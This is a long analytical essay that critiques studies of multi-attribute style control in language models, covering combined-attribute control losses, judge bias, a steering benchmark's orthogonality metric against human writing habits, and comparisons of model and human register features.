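As a result, going from a perfect ranking to one with a single swapped pair counts as a much bigger loss than falling from 0.9 to 0.5. Qwen's control of persuasiveness in descriptions of data fell from 0.99 to 0.90 in the fixed version, with a test statistic of 12.64. Llama's control of humour in the same task fell further, from 0.73 to 0.31, but the test statistic was only 4.49. The tests are good evidence that perfect rankings became rarer, but they don't reliably measure how large the losses were.

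### The evidence that the pairs are independent

The researchers call the losses surprising because the paired attributes "should in principle be separable". They cite four sources for this claim, but none measured whether the attributes in each pair vary independently in people's writing.

Biber's 1995 book *Dimensions of Register Variation* compares register dimensions across languages. Of the six attributes, only persuasiveness comes close to matching one of Biber's dimensions, the fourth, which measures overt persuasion. Humour, which is paired with persuasiveness, matches none, so we can't use the dimensions to tell whether the two are independent. Formality and assertiveness both have features on the first dimension. Even if each attribute had its own dimension, the dimensions could still correlate.

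*Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction* (Bar-Or, Regev and colleagues, 2022) is the source for clarity and politeness. It reports an experiment in which pairs of engineering students played a computer game. One player uncovered a picture bit by bit and guessed a word that described it, while the other saw the whole picture and sent feedback and hints. In the polite version, players could choose between several messages, and the software added a friendly emoji to the feedback. In the less polite version, the only feedback they could send was "You're wrong, your guess is incorrect". To vary clarity, Bar-Or and colleagues changed the amount of needless detail in the messages, the relevance of the written hints, and the size of a circle that marked part of the picture.

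The players noticed the difference in politeness but not the difference in clarity. Bar-Or and colleagues conclude that the two are separable, because neither change affected how players perceived the other quality. This doesn't follow, because if players didn't notice that messages had become less clear, the experiment can't show whether less clear messages seem less polite.

The polite version also raised one of the two clarity ratings. Players who were guessing agreed more strongly that the software let them send exactly the information they wanted (an average of 5.27 out of 7, compared with 3.88 in the less polite version). This is probably because the polite version gave them more messages to choose from, so the same change made the game both more polite and more expressive.

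The players' ratings also suggest some overlap. The two politeness ratings correlated with each other at 0.60 and the two clarity ratings at 0.37. Correlations between a politeness rating and a clarity rating ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, so the highest matched the correlation between the two clarity ratings. To count as distinct under Campbell and Fiske's comparison, the clarity ratings would have to correlate more strongly with each other than with the politeness ratings. The test is rough, because one rating of each quality concerned the software and the other concerned the partner. But the result doesn't support independence, and Bar-Or and colleagues describe clarity and politeness as "different concepts with unclear boundaries".

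The remaining two sources, from 1979 and 1984, are factor analyses of the Rathus Assertiveness Schedule, a questionnaire about how people behave in situations such as defending their rights or going on a date. The 1984 study combined it with a questionnaire on anxiety about speaking to others, and found factors such as apprehension about public speaking and contentiousness. These factors describe differences between people, not between pieces of writing. An outspoken person can write a tentative email, so the factors do not show whether assertive writing tends to be formal or informal.

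In *Behavioral components of assertion*, Kolotkin, Wiekiewicz and colleagues (1984) found that ratings of overall assertion included the way people spoke and their nonverbal behaviour as well as what they said. A reader has only the words, and so may take a formal tone as a sign of assertiveness.

### Is it enough that users can tell the attributes apart?

In reply to this criticism, the researchers write that their conclusions don't require the attributes to be independent, or separate inside the model. Users only need to tell the attributes apart well enough to request a level of each, such as "high clarity, low politeness". A good control method should then deliver both levels, however closely the attributes are linked.

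This is a fair standard for a product. A user who asks for a serious but persuasive letter and gets jokes has reason to complain, whatever the cause. But some combinations of levels are impossible even when people can name the two attributes separately. For example, the number of words in a text is distinct from the number of sentences, but nobody can write ten sentences in five words. A model's failure at such a request is not evidence about its ability to combine attributes.

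Several requests in the experiment nearly contradict themselves. One is for an argument that supports a claim but has no persuasiveness. Another is for a description with no clarity at all, but a reader has to understand some of the text to recognise it as a description, and more to recognise it as polite.

The researchers also assume, without testing it, that people can tell the attributes apart in these texts. They could have asked one group of readers to rank the texts by formality and another to rank them by assertiveness, without showing either group GPT-4.1's ranking. If the two rankings were nearly the same even when the requested levels differed, either the model had failed to separate the attributes or readers couldn't distinguish them. To find out which, the researchers could repeat the test with texts written by skilled writers for the same requests.

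Defining the attributes would also help. The prompts only name them, and GPT-4.1 receives no definition when it compares texts. In the published example of a comparison, GPT-4.1 has to choose the more formal of two arguments against identity checks on social media. Both arguments discuss formality, and one warns that checks would make online spaces "feel more formal and restrictive". The model that wrote them may have treated formality partly as a topic to write about. Likewise, when the larger Llama had to continue a story about a man in a noisy cinema with some persuasiveness, it had him ask for quiet. The man tries to persuade others, but it isn't clear that the story itself is persuasive.

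Gemma's results for clarity also suggest that it and GPT-4.1, the judge, applied different meanings of the term. When Gemma described structured data with politeness fixed at 4, its control of clarity was −0.44. A model that ignored the clarity level would score close to 0, so Gemma must have responded to the level, but in a way that GPT-4.1 usually rated as less clear. Perhaps it added explanations to make a bare fact clearer, and GPT-4.1 gave the bare fact a higher rating. Giving the model and the judge the same definition would show how much of the apparent loss comes from such differences.

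### Combinations that hardly exist in writing

Some combinations may be possible but so rare that neither models nor people have much practice with them. If this explains the losses, control should be weak at particular combinations of levels and strong elsewhere. Gemma's control of politeness fits this explanation in one task but not in the others.

| Clarity level | Arguments | Stories | Descriptions of data |
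|---|---|---|---|
| No level requested | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

In descriptions of data, Gemma controls politeness nearly as well at clarity 4 as without any clarity level, but poorly at clarity 0. A plausible reason is that the descriptions are short. A sentence about a basketball player's team has little room for politeness, and an unclear sentence has even less. Stories and arguments are longer, and in them Gemma controls politeness well even at clarity 0. Writing can therefore be both polite and unclear, though this may be nearly impossible in a one-sentence description.

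Gemma's control of assertiveness follows the same pattern. In descriptions of data, it was 0.95 when assertiveness was controlled alone, 0.28 when formality was also set to 0, and 0.86 when formality was set to 4. Most of the drop is at the low end of the formality scale, so the average over all five levels, 0.72, would wrongly suggest a moderate weakness throughout.

The best control experiment would be a human baseline, in which skilled writers get the same prompts and levels and the same judge ranks their texts. If their control of politeness also collapsed at clarity 0, the problem would be in the request, whereas control near 0.9 would show a limit of the model. The writers should produce texts at all five levels without seeing the model's texts, so that they don't imitate how the model rendered each level.

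An easier check is to search a large collection of human texts for formal but unassertive descriptions. This would show whether such descriptions are rare, but not whether they are difficult to write. Kang and Hovy's results for GPT-2 had the same ambiguity.

### A judge that confuses attributes

GPT-4.1 might rate an assertive text as more formal than it is. Comparing the two versions of the experiment would partly test this, though the researchers don't use them that way. In the fixed version, all five texts should be about equally assertive, so the error would raise their formality ratings by roughly the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. In the random version, the increase would vary from text to text and disturb the ranking, so the error should affect the results mainly in that version.

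Averaged over the three larger models, control falls from 0.83 with one attribute to 0.66 with a second attribute at a fixed level, and to 0.62 with a second attribute at random levels. About four-fifths of the loss occurs even when the second level is fixed, so a simple halo effect is unlikely to be the main cause. Even the further drop of 0.04 may not come from the judge, because changing a text's assertiveness can actually make it more or less formal.

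The larger Llama's control of formality in arguments is one case where confusion may matter more, since the random version lowered it from 0.56 to 0.41.

This reasoning assumes that the model kept the second attribute constant. If Llama's texts became more assertive as it made them more formal, the judge's extra credit could change the ranking in the fixed version too. To settle the question, the researchers would need texts whose formality and assertiveness they knew independently of GPT-4.1. An editor could write versions of an argument that differ only in formality, and others that differ only in assertiveness. Separate groups of readers would confirm the differences, and GPT-4.1 would then rank the versions by formality. If it ranked the more assertive versions as more formal when readers saw no difference in formality, its formality rankings would depend partly on assertiveness.

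### A narrower range

Rank correlation depends only on whether the texts are in the right order, not on how far apart they are. A model could get a perfect score by making each text only slightly funnier than the last, as long as the judge noticed every step. But when the steps are small, chance variation in the texts is more likely to put them in the wrong order.

An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose we could measure humour on a 100-point scale, and a text's humour varied randomly around its intended strength with a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also that the model spaced its five levels evenly and the judge made no mistakes.

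| Distance from level 0 to level 4 | Neighbouring levels in the right order | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 92% | 0.97 |
| 20 points | 76% | 0.85 |
| 10 points | 64% | 0.59 |

Halving the range lowers the average correlation from 0.97 to 0.85, a drop as large as many of those in the experiment. Text the model wrote to be as funny as possible would still be rated funnier than text it wrote to be least funny more than 99 percent of the time. A user who wanted only "a little funnier" or "much funnier" might not notice any loss of control.

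A narrower range could be sensible. A fundraising letter that is as persuasive as possible may have room for one good joke, while a letter that doesn't need to persuade can have one in every line. "Maximal presence" of humour would then mean less humour when persuasiveness is also at its maximum, as it would for a skilled writer. But the range can also narrow because the model puts jokes into texts that should have none, which is an error.

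The researchers rank each set of five texts separately, so they can't tell from the scores whether the range changed. To find out, they could have the judge compare texts across conditions, for example a humour-4 text written with no persuasiveness level and one written at persuasiveness 4. They could then place all the texts on one scale, as Zhou and colleagues did with Elo ratings. Several texts written at each level would show how much texts at the same level vary by chance. If the range shrank but this random variation stayed the same, the narrower range would explain at least part of the lower correlation.

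### The burden of a second instruction

Perhaps any extra instruction would weaken control, because the model has more to track. The model also has to match each number to the right attribute. Asked for humour at 1 and persuasiveness at 3, it might swap the numbers and write something rather funny and barely persuasive. That would be a failure to follow instructions, but it wouldn't show that the model has trouble combining the two styles.

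Gemma's results show that the burden of a second instruction can't fully explain the weaker control. Its prompts for polite descriptions at clarity 0 and clarity 4 differ by only one digit, but its control of politeness was 0.42 with one and 0.94 with the other. If the burden alone were responsible, the loss should be similar at both levels. In this task, at least, most of the loss depends on the content of the second instruction.

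For the other cases, the researchers could replace the second attribute with something unrelated to style that also has five levels, such as the number of place names in the text. If control of formality fell as much with place names as with assertiveness, the burden of meeting two requests at once would be enough to explain the drop. They could also give the two style requests one at a time, asking the model to write a formal text and then revise it to be more assertive. If that worked better, the model would be able to produce the combination but not to plan for both attributes at once.

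### Losses that do come from the model

Comparing the models is the best way to find avoidable losses. In stories, Gemma's control of clarity fell from 0.92 to 0.35 when the researchers added a fixed level of politeness, while Qwen's fell only from 0.89 to 0.74. Both models had the same prompts and the same judge, GPT-4.1, and controlled clarity alone almost equally well. Qwen's score shows that a model can vary clarity at a fixed level of politeness and that the judge can recognise this, so much of Gemma's loss must come from how Gemma writes. The comparison can't explain Qwen's own loss, which might remain even if the writing were perfect.

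Some of the printed examples are also clear failures. When asked only for humour at level 4, the larger Llama wrote that Gaines's team spirit was "as strong as the peach cobbler at the local diner". It wrote the same sentence word for word when asked for humour at level 0 and persuasiveness at level 3. The mistake is obvious without a judge. The combination is not hard to achieve, since Llama praised Gaines's "impressive skills and dedication" and made no joke when asked for persuasiveness at level 3 with no mention of humour.

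The same thing happened in an argument about online privacy. With humour at 0 and persuasiveness at 3, Llama compared life online to the TV show *Big Brother*, "minus the cool prize money". With humour at 0 alone, it wrote a wholly serious argument. Mentioning persuasiveness seems to have made it respond to "no humour" by joking, which would also narrow the range between levels 0 and 4. The paper prints only a few examples, so we can't tell how common this is.

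Llama can fail to distinguish levels even when it is controlling only one attribute. In the printed example, its stories at persuasiveness 2 and 3 are identical. The model scored 0.80 for control of persuasiveness in stories, so a high average can hide cases in which it made no distinction between two levels.

Larger models may lose less control when a second attribute is fixed. The researchers tested Gemma models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, which allows a rough comparison. In descriptions of data, the smaller model scored 0.90 for formality alone and the larger one 0.93. With assertiveness fixed, those scores fell to 0.30 and 0.77. For humour, fixing persuasiveness lowered the smaller model's score from 0.86 to 0.39 and the larger one's from 0.94 to 0.88. The models differed little when they controlled either attribute alone, so a benchmark that tested attributes one at a time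 would have missed most of the larger model's advantage.

Factors other than size also matter, since the 4-billion-parameter Gemma kept much better control of formality in arguments than the 11-billion-parameter Llama (0.88 compared with 0.56). The researchers tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters and acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable than any of the six.

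## When is an unrequested change of style the model's fault?

People who ask for a rewrite usually name only one or two attributes, so a user who wants a harder text may get one that is also more formal. The extra formality is an error if the user asked for formality to stay the same and the model could have kept it there. If the user didn't mention formality, a fairer test is whether it rose more than it would have in a person's rewrite. Chang and colleagues measure such side effects in detail, but their benchmark compares each output only with the target.

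### Requests as movements on a map

The benchmark represents every text as a point on four axes (formality, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary and length). Each axis covers the middle 95 percent of the human texts, so reading difficulty runs from grade 2.8 to grade 12.9, formality from 40.4 to 69.1 points, and length from 78 to 1,509 words.

Let d be the requested move, from source text to target, and m the actual move, from source text to output. Double bars stand for the length of a move, and a is how far the text moved along the requested direction, which is (m · d) ÷ ‖d‖. The benchmark's three scores are then:

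steering error = ‖d − m‖

miscalibration = | ‖d‖ − a | ÷ ‖d‖

orthogonality = √(‖m‖² − a²) ÷ ‖m‖

Orthogonality is the share of the movement that went off the requested direction, so it ignores how large the movement was. A model that raises reading difficulty by the requested 0.4 and formality by an unrequested 0.2 scores 0.45, while a model that changes only formality, by just 0.05, gets the worst possible score of 1.

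The main test consisted of 2,048 requests, with 32 targets for each of 64 source texts. Every request changed three attributes by between 0.1 and 0.7 and kept the fourth at its original level. The prompt named the three attributes and added that the model "MUST not change anything else about the other parts of the text", even if the result sounded awkward. This instruction therefore covered the fourth attribute without naming it.

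Because three attributes were supposed to change, a text can depart from the requested direction even if the fourth stays the same. Suppose a user asks for rises of 0.3 in formality, reading difficulty and length, and the model delivers 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. Vocabulary doesn't change, as it shouldn't, but orthogonality is 0.66. Chang and colleagues describe orthogonality as a measure of side effects, but in this test it also measures whether the model got the proportions of the requested changes right.

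### Errors on the map

Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for points chosen at random. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. If Llama's error were the same on all four axes, it would be about 0.23 on each, or roughly two school grades, six points of formality and 320 words.

Llama 3.3 70B had the best median orthogonality of the models tested, at 0.718. An output with that score has moved slightly further away from the requested line than along it. A model that moved texts in random directions would have a median of about 0.91 on a four-dimensional map, so Llama was better than chance but far from accurate. Larger models improved mainly on miscalibration, where the median fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version, and hardly improved on orthogonality. The newest models tested were from the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones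 have appeared since.

Chang and colleagues looked at requests to change a text's reading difficulty but not its formality. They found that Llama 3.3 70B tended to make informal, easy texts more formal and more difficult, a pattern the researchers call a "current".

The same tendency affected requests that named both attributes. Llama's median steering error was 0.404 when reading difficulty and formality had to change in the same direction, as in "harder to read and more formal", and 0.535 when they had to change in opposite directions, as in "harder to read and less formal". GPT-4.1 and the largest DeepSeek and Qwen models in the test also did worse when the directions were opposite.

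### What would ordinary habits score?

These scores treat changing reading difficulty alone as no harder than changing it by the same amount while also raising formality. Suppose formality and reading difficulty correlate at 0.7 in human texts and have the same spread. Equal spread is a reasonable assumption here because the benchmark stretches the middle 95 percent of each attribute to the same length. For a writer who follows the pattern of those texts, the best guess for the change in formality is then 0.7 times the change in reading difficulty.

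If a user asks this writer to raise difficulty by 0.4, we would expect formality to rise by 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28. The writer then moves √(0.4² + 0.28²), or about 0.49, on the map, and the 0.28 rise in formality is at right angles to the request. Orthogonality is 0.28 ÷ 0.49, or 0.57. More than half of the movement counts as a side effect, although formality rose exactly as much as we would expect from the human texts.

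The Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure in statistics, takes the correlation into account. For a move of x on one axis and y on the other, with correlation r and equal spread, it is proportional to:

√((x² − 2rxy + y²) ÷ (1 − r²))

The requested move, with x = 0.4 and y = 0, measures √(0.16 ÷ 0.51), or 0.56. The habitual move, with x = 0.4 and y = 0.28, measures 0.40. The requested move is shorter in ordinary distance, but it takes the text further from the usual pattern of human writing. The table gives the results for other correlations.

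| Correlation in human texts | Expected rise in formality | Orthogonality of the habitual move | Adjusted length, requested move | Adjusted length, habitual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

The benchmark's scores are fair to the habitual writer only if the correlation is close to zero.

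But using the adjusted distance in the formula for orthogonality would be a mistake, because it measures how unusual a request is, not whether the writer fulfilled it. With a correlation of 0.7, it would raise the habitual writer's score from 0.57 to 0.70. The writer missed the target only in formality, and a change in formality alone is unusual in human texts, so the adjusted distance makes the miss larger. A tester needs to report both how far formality ended up from its target, here 0.28, and how far from what a person would have produced, here zero.

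The adjustment also matters for requests to move the two attributes in opposite directions. Before adjustment, raising both by 0.3 covers the same distance as raising one by 0.3 and lowering the other by 0.3. With a correlation of 0.7, the adjusted distances are 0.33 and 0.77. People would probably find the second request harder too, so some of the gap between 0.404 and 0.535 may come from the difficulty of the requests rather than from Llama. We can't say how much without people's attempts at the same requests.

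### The correlation in human writing

The 0.49 in the table is a correlation measured by Lahiri, Mitra and Lu in *Informality Judgment at Sentence Level and Experiments with Formality Score*. They applied the benchmark's two formulas to 400 documents, and the correlation rose to 0.60 when they used ranks. The documents came equally from four sources, whose average formality and difficulty rise together. Forum threads scored 58.5 for formality and grade 6.1 for difficulty, academic papers scored 68.6 and grade 12.6, and blogs and news fell in between. The correlation among news articles alone might therefore be weaker. The best figure for judging the benchmark would come from its own 8,303 human texts.

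Perceived formality may be more closely related to difficulty. *A Measure of Text Formality as a Human Construct* (Li, Cheng and Graesser, 2015) fitted a formality score to four students' ratings of 390 excerpts from school texts. The score explained 61 percent of the variance in Flesch-Kincaid grade, a correlation of about 0.78. The correlation is probably lower for writing in general, because the excerpts came in equal numbers from 13 grade levels, which spreads difficulty widely, and because the students were told that formal texts tend to have complex syntax.

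Other evidence also suggests that formal text is harder to read. *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature* (2015) reports that people rate longer sentences as more formal, and sentence length is one of the two variables in the Flesch-Kincaid formula. In *FAME-MT Dataset* (2024), a collection of sentences for machine translation, informal samples were easier to read than formal ones in every language pair.

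All these studies compare different texts, whereas the benchmark requires a new version of the same text. Someone who edits a letter to make it more formal may leave its sentences about the same length, even if formal letters generally have longer ones. Evidence from rewriting is therefore more relevant, but there is less of it.

Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, had crowd workers rewrite more than 100,000 informal sentences from Yahoo Answers in a formal style. In the half about entertainment and music, average sentence length rose only from 11.93 to 12.56 words. That adds a quarter of a grade to reading difficulty, or about 0.02 on the benchmark's scale. In a small sample of rewrites that they examined, the most common edits were rephrasing (47 percent), capitalisation (46 percent) and punctuation (40 percent). Changes to capitalisation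 and punctuation don't necessarily make a text harder to read. But the workers may also have chosen longer words, which affect the grade much more than an extra half a word per sentence.

These rewrites would make a useful human baseline if someone scored them with the benchmark's formulas. One worker, for example, changed "Gotta see both sides of the story" to "You have to consider both sides of the story". The rewrite is plainly more formal and about one grade level harder to read, but its Heylighen-Dewaele formality score falls from 64 to 56 because the worker added a pronoun and no nouns. A single sentence is too short for a reliable score, but the example shows that a person can fulfil a request for formality and still lower the score.

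People who simplify texts also change more than one feature. In *Text simplification and comprehensible input*, Crossley, Allen and McNamara compared 300 news texts that writers had simplified by intuition for beginner, intermediate and advanced learners, and found significant linguistic differences between the levels. A benchmark that required a change in one measured feature and nothing else would penalise such writers for simplifying in the usual way.

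### Does the entanglement come from the model?

Chang and colleagues hold that a model can change formality and reading difficulty separately, and they write that a preliminary study "suggests that the entanglement is LLM-induced". If they are right, human habits would be a poor excuse when a model is asked to change one and also changes the other.

The study used Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites, with 128 attempts at each request. For each attribute, a regression predicted the level in the output from the level in the source text and the changes requested, with an adjustment for each source text. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted levels. Chang and colleagues then compared correlations between attributes in the source texts with correlations between the residuals. They found that many of the positive correlations in the source texts became negative in the residuals, and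 they infer that the model itself changes how the attributes vary together.

The inference may be correct for the variation the residuals capture, but that is only the chance variation between attempts at the same request, which excludes the side effect. Suppose that every request to raise difficulty by 0.4 also raised formality by 0.28. Because the regression includes the requested changes as predictors, it would predict the rise in formality. The residuals would be zero, and the analysis would miss the entanglement.

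The change of sign also fits badly with the explanation. Where a residual correlation is negative, attempts that came out higher than predicted on one attribute tended to come out lower than predicted on the other. The map shows difficulty and formality increasing together, so a negative correlation between them could hardly be the cause.

The source texts are also a doubtful standard for human writing. Chang and colleagues chose 64 of them to cover the map evenly, which weakens any correlation in the original collection. In the appendix, they conclude more cautiously that failures of control may come from the model as well as from its training data.

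A more direct test would compare how much formality rises, on average, per unit of requested difficulty when the model rewrites a text and when people do. If it rose by 0.7 for both, the model would be matching human habit. If it rose by 0.3 for people and 0.7 for the model, more than half of the model's increase would be beyond what human habit explains. The regression coefficients could supply the model's figure, but there is no human figure to compare it with.

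### Requests the models could have met

A model has less excuse for following human habit when the user explicitly asks for something unusual. It can still fail such a request because no good text satisfies it. Chang and colleagues assume that every target is feasible, and they choose targets that keep each attribute within its own range. This rules out requests to make a text with the maximum formality score more formal, but it doesn't guarantee that any text combines the four requested levels.

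In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) divide the shortfall between the best conceivable output and the one a user gets into two parts. The producibility gap is the difference between the best conceivable output and the best one the model can produce. The steerability gap is the difference between the best one the model can produce and the one the user gets. To measure the steerability gap alone, they ask people to make the model reproduce one of its own outputs, so the target is always one the model can produce.

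In the main experiment, with ten image generators, other people rated 60 percent of the attempts as unsatisfactory. After five tries, the last image was closer to the target than the first only 62 percent of the time, when chance would give 50. A smaller experiment with language models had similar results. A model can therefore be able to produce an output that users struggle to get from it.

Repeated attempts give some idea of which of the benchmark's targets a model can reach, even though the targets don't come from existing texts. When Chang and colleagues let Llama 3.1 8B try each request four times and kept the best result, its median steering error fell to 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's error on a single try. Its median orthogonality fell to 0.673, lower than any model achieved in one attempt. The model could therefore reach some of the targets it missed on the first try. Each doubling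 of the number of attempts lowered the median error by no more than 0.031.

Changing the prompt reduced miscalibration more than it reduced side effects. Llama 3.1 8B's median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when the prompt suggested specific edits and no longer told the model to change nothing else. The original instruction may have made the model too cautious, since making a text harder to read requires changing its words or sentences. Orthogonality, which measures side effects, stayed high with every prompt.

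Training had a larger effect. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward, and based the reward on steering error. They used a simpler map with only reading difficulty and formality, and each request changed one and held the other constant. The table gives average scores on 1,024 new requests of the same kind.

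| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

A model that returns the text unchanged has a miscalibration of exactly 1, so the untrained model, at 0.986, was barely better than no rewriting. It copied the text in 135 cases, which made its orthogonality look better than it was, because a copy has no side effects. After training, the model stopped copying and came much closer to its targets, closer even than the best of 128 earlier attempts. Many of the requests it had failed were therefore feasible, at least by the formulas used to measure success.

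Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests that changed both attributes, which were absent from its training. They report that it became better at controlling the two independently on these requests, because the gap in orthogonality between the two kinds of request nearly vanished.

| Request | Orthogonality before training | Orthogonality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Move both in the same direction | 0.216 | 0.322 |
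| Move them in opposite directions | 0.330 | 0.317 |
| Gap | 0.114 | 0.005 |

The gap closed mainly because the model got worse at moving both attributes in the same direction. Its score on opposite requests improved by only 0.013, while its score on same-direction requests worsened by 0.106. The closed gap is therefore weak evidence that the model can control the attributes independently. Training on single attributes may have weakened a tendency to move both together, which had helped with same-direction requests. The untrained model may also have left more of these texts unchanged, which would have made its earlier scores look better than they should.

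A printed example is better evidence that independent control is possible. The request was to make an informal post about a woman moving back to Toronto more formal but easier to read. The untrained model called her "the individual in question" and raised the average number of syllables per word from 1.1 to 1.7, which adds about seven grades to the reading level. The trained model used fewer long words and cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. Its version was more formal and slightly easier to read than the original. Splitting sentences is an ordinary editing technique, so the increase in difficulty was the untrained model's fault.

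The trained model made a different kind of mistake when asked to make a news story about the singer Natalia Kills much more informal and change nothing else. It wrote that she was "totally getting roasted on Twitter" and added so many filler phrases that the average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words. Formality fell from 56.7 to 39.4 points, as requested, but reading difficulty rose from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6. Based on the correlation of 0.49 that Lahiri and colleagues found, we would expect such a fall in formality to make the text nearly three grades easier. The increase in difficulty therefore broke the instruction and also went against the usual pattern in human writing.

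Yet the orthogonality of this rewrite is only 0.43, compared with 0.57 for the hypothetical writer who followed human habit. The benchmark ignores the direction of an unrequested change, so it can give a better score to the stranger of two side effects.

Readers' judgments of what changed may also differ from the formulas' results. As a check, Chang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B compare rewrites with their originals. Its judgments matched the formula's 73 percent of the time on which version was more formal, and 84 percent of the time on which was longer. Length can be counted, so some of the mismatches must be Llama's mistakes. But a reader may well not notice a small side effect on formality, or may think it went in the opposite direction.

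### When the request says nothing

Some requests don't name an attribute to change. *Can Grammarly and ChatGPT accelerate language change?* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was given sentences from a corpus of American English and asked to make them better. It shortened the average sentence from 17.6 words to 14.4, but the score for reading ease fell from 61.6 to 54.7. Shorter sentences raise that score, so ChatGPT must have chosen longer words. The writing assistant Grammarly shortened the same sentences almost as much but left reading ease nearly unchanged, at 62.4. "Better" doesn't specify a change on any of the benchmark's dimensions, so no change can be classed as orthogonal to the request, and we can't tell from the request alone whether the longer words were a fault. The answer may depend on whether the user wanted clearer sentences or more precise words.

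Most requests name only some features of style, so a tester has to decide what should happen to the others. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, use a different standard from the benchmark's. They took 13 style words from published chatbot prompts, such as "friendly", "professional" and "curious", and tested eight models, including GPT-5-mini. A judge model compared each styled answer with a neutral one of similar length. For example, when the prompt asked Llama 3.1 8B to be friendly, the judge rated its answer more professional than the neutral one only 37.6 percent of the time.

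Cho and colleagues count such a shift as a side effect only if it is the opposite of what they would expect from the similarity of the two style words. They measure similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent how words are used. "Friendly" and "professional" are more similar than the average pair on their list, so the researchers expect the two qualities to rise together and count the fall in professionalism as a side effect.

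This standard allows some unrequested changes, but similar words needn't describe qualities that occur together. "Hot" and "cold" appear in many of the same sentences but have opposite meanings. Many people would expect a friendlier message to sound less professional. The standard also doesn't count unwelcome changes that the words' similarity would predict. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't show whether a change conflicts with users' expectations.

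They found that in everyday conversations, prompts for "helpful" made answers more outgoing, but prompts for "outgoing" made them less helpful. This is hard to attribute to human habit by any standard, because a correlation has the same sign in both directions. If helpful people tend to write more outgoingly, then outgoing writing should on average be more helpful, and a model that followed the correlation would raise both qualities whichever one was requested. There may be an innocent explanation, since a chatbot's neutral answers are already helpful and have little room to become more so. Even so, a tester who asks for each of two attributes in turn can detect side effects that a single correlation can't explain.

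Cho and colleagues also tested what happens when the user asks for both qualities. For each model, in both everyday conversations and practical tasks, they picked the side effect that ranked highest on their score and added the affected quality to the prompt, as in "Please be friendly but professional". The added quality moved to the desired side of the neutral answer in 14 of 16 cases. With Gemma 4 31B, the judge found 61 percent of answers more professional than the neutral ones, up from 16 percent. The first quality's score fell by 13.5 points on average, but it lost its advantage over the neutral answer in only two cases. Most of the models could therefore express both qualities to some degree, and the original side effect was a default that a clearer request could change.

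A default can still be poor. Cho and colleagues mention an earlier project whose developers prompted an AI doctor to be friendly and professional. Had they written only "friendly", they would surely still have wanted it to sound like a doctor. Judging the model by a correlation across all kinds of writing would excuse too much, because that writing includes chats between friends, where nobody needs to sound professional. The relevant comparison is with doctors who write warmly to their patients.

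## How closely do language models reproduce human register patterns?

Several research groups have studied the style that language models default to when a prompt doesn't specify one. They counted Biber's features in texts written by models and by people. Most models write more densely and less personally than people do in the same register, but the size of the gap depends on the model, the register and the task.

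### Continuing a text that a person began

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, collected 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, and film and TV scripts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to six models, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the results with the human-written second passage. Because some models refused or gave unusable answers, only 8,290 texts had a usable continuation from every model.

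The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Llama 3. Two of the Llama versions were base models, trained only to predict how a text continues. The other four models were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to answer questions and carry out requests.

The instruction-tuned models had strong grammatical habits. The table shows some of GPT-4o's, with the dimension to which each feature belongs.

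| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's | Biber's dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | "Leaning on the bar, he ordered" | 5.3 times | Second (narrative) |
| Nominalisations | "development" | 2.1 times | Third (elaborated reference) |
| Phrasal coordination | "economic and social" | 1.9 times | Third (elaborated reference) |
| Passives that omit the actor | "The plan was dropped" | About half | Fifth (abstract) |

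Reinhart and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the writer of a passage, either a person or one of the six models, from Biber's features. It was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model, such as Llama 3 8B and 70B, and it mistook only 4.2 percent of the models' passages for human ones. A classifier could be this accurate even if the models got the register right, because it can recognise a writer by one habit that doesn't change the register, such as using too many participial clauses in a news report.

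Biber's features count grammatical constructions and broad classes of words, so they can also miss differences in word choice that a reader would notice at once. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of its passages. A sports report that overused such words could still match human sports reports on all six dimensions.

### Shifts on the six dimensions

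Milička and colleagues gave 16 models the first 500 words of texts from BE21, a corpus of contemporary British English, and asked the instruction-tuned ones to continue in the same manner and style. They then scored the continuations on Biber's dimensions.

People's texts also change as they go on. On the first dimension, the later parts of the human texts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the openings. Milička and colleagues therefore compared each model's continuation with the person's, and normalised the result by how much the two parts of the human texts differ:

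normalised shift = average of (human continuation − model continuation) ÷ standard error of (human continuation − human opening)

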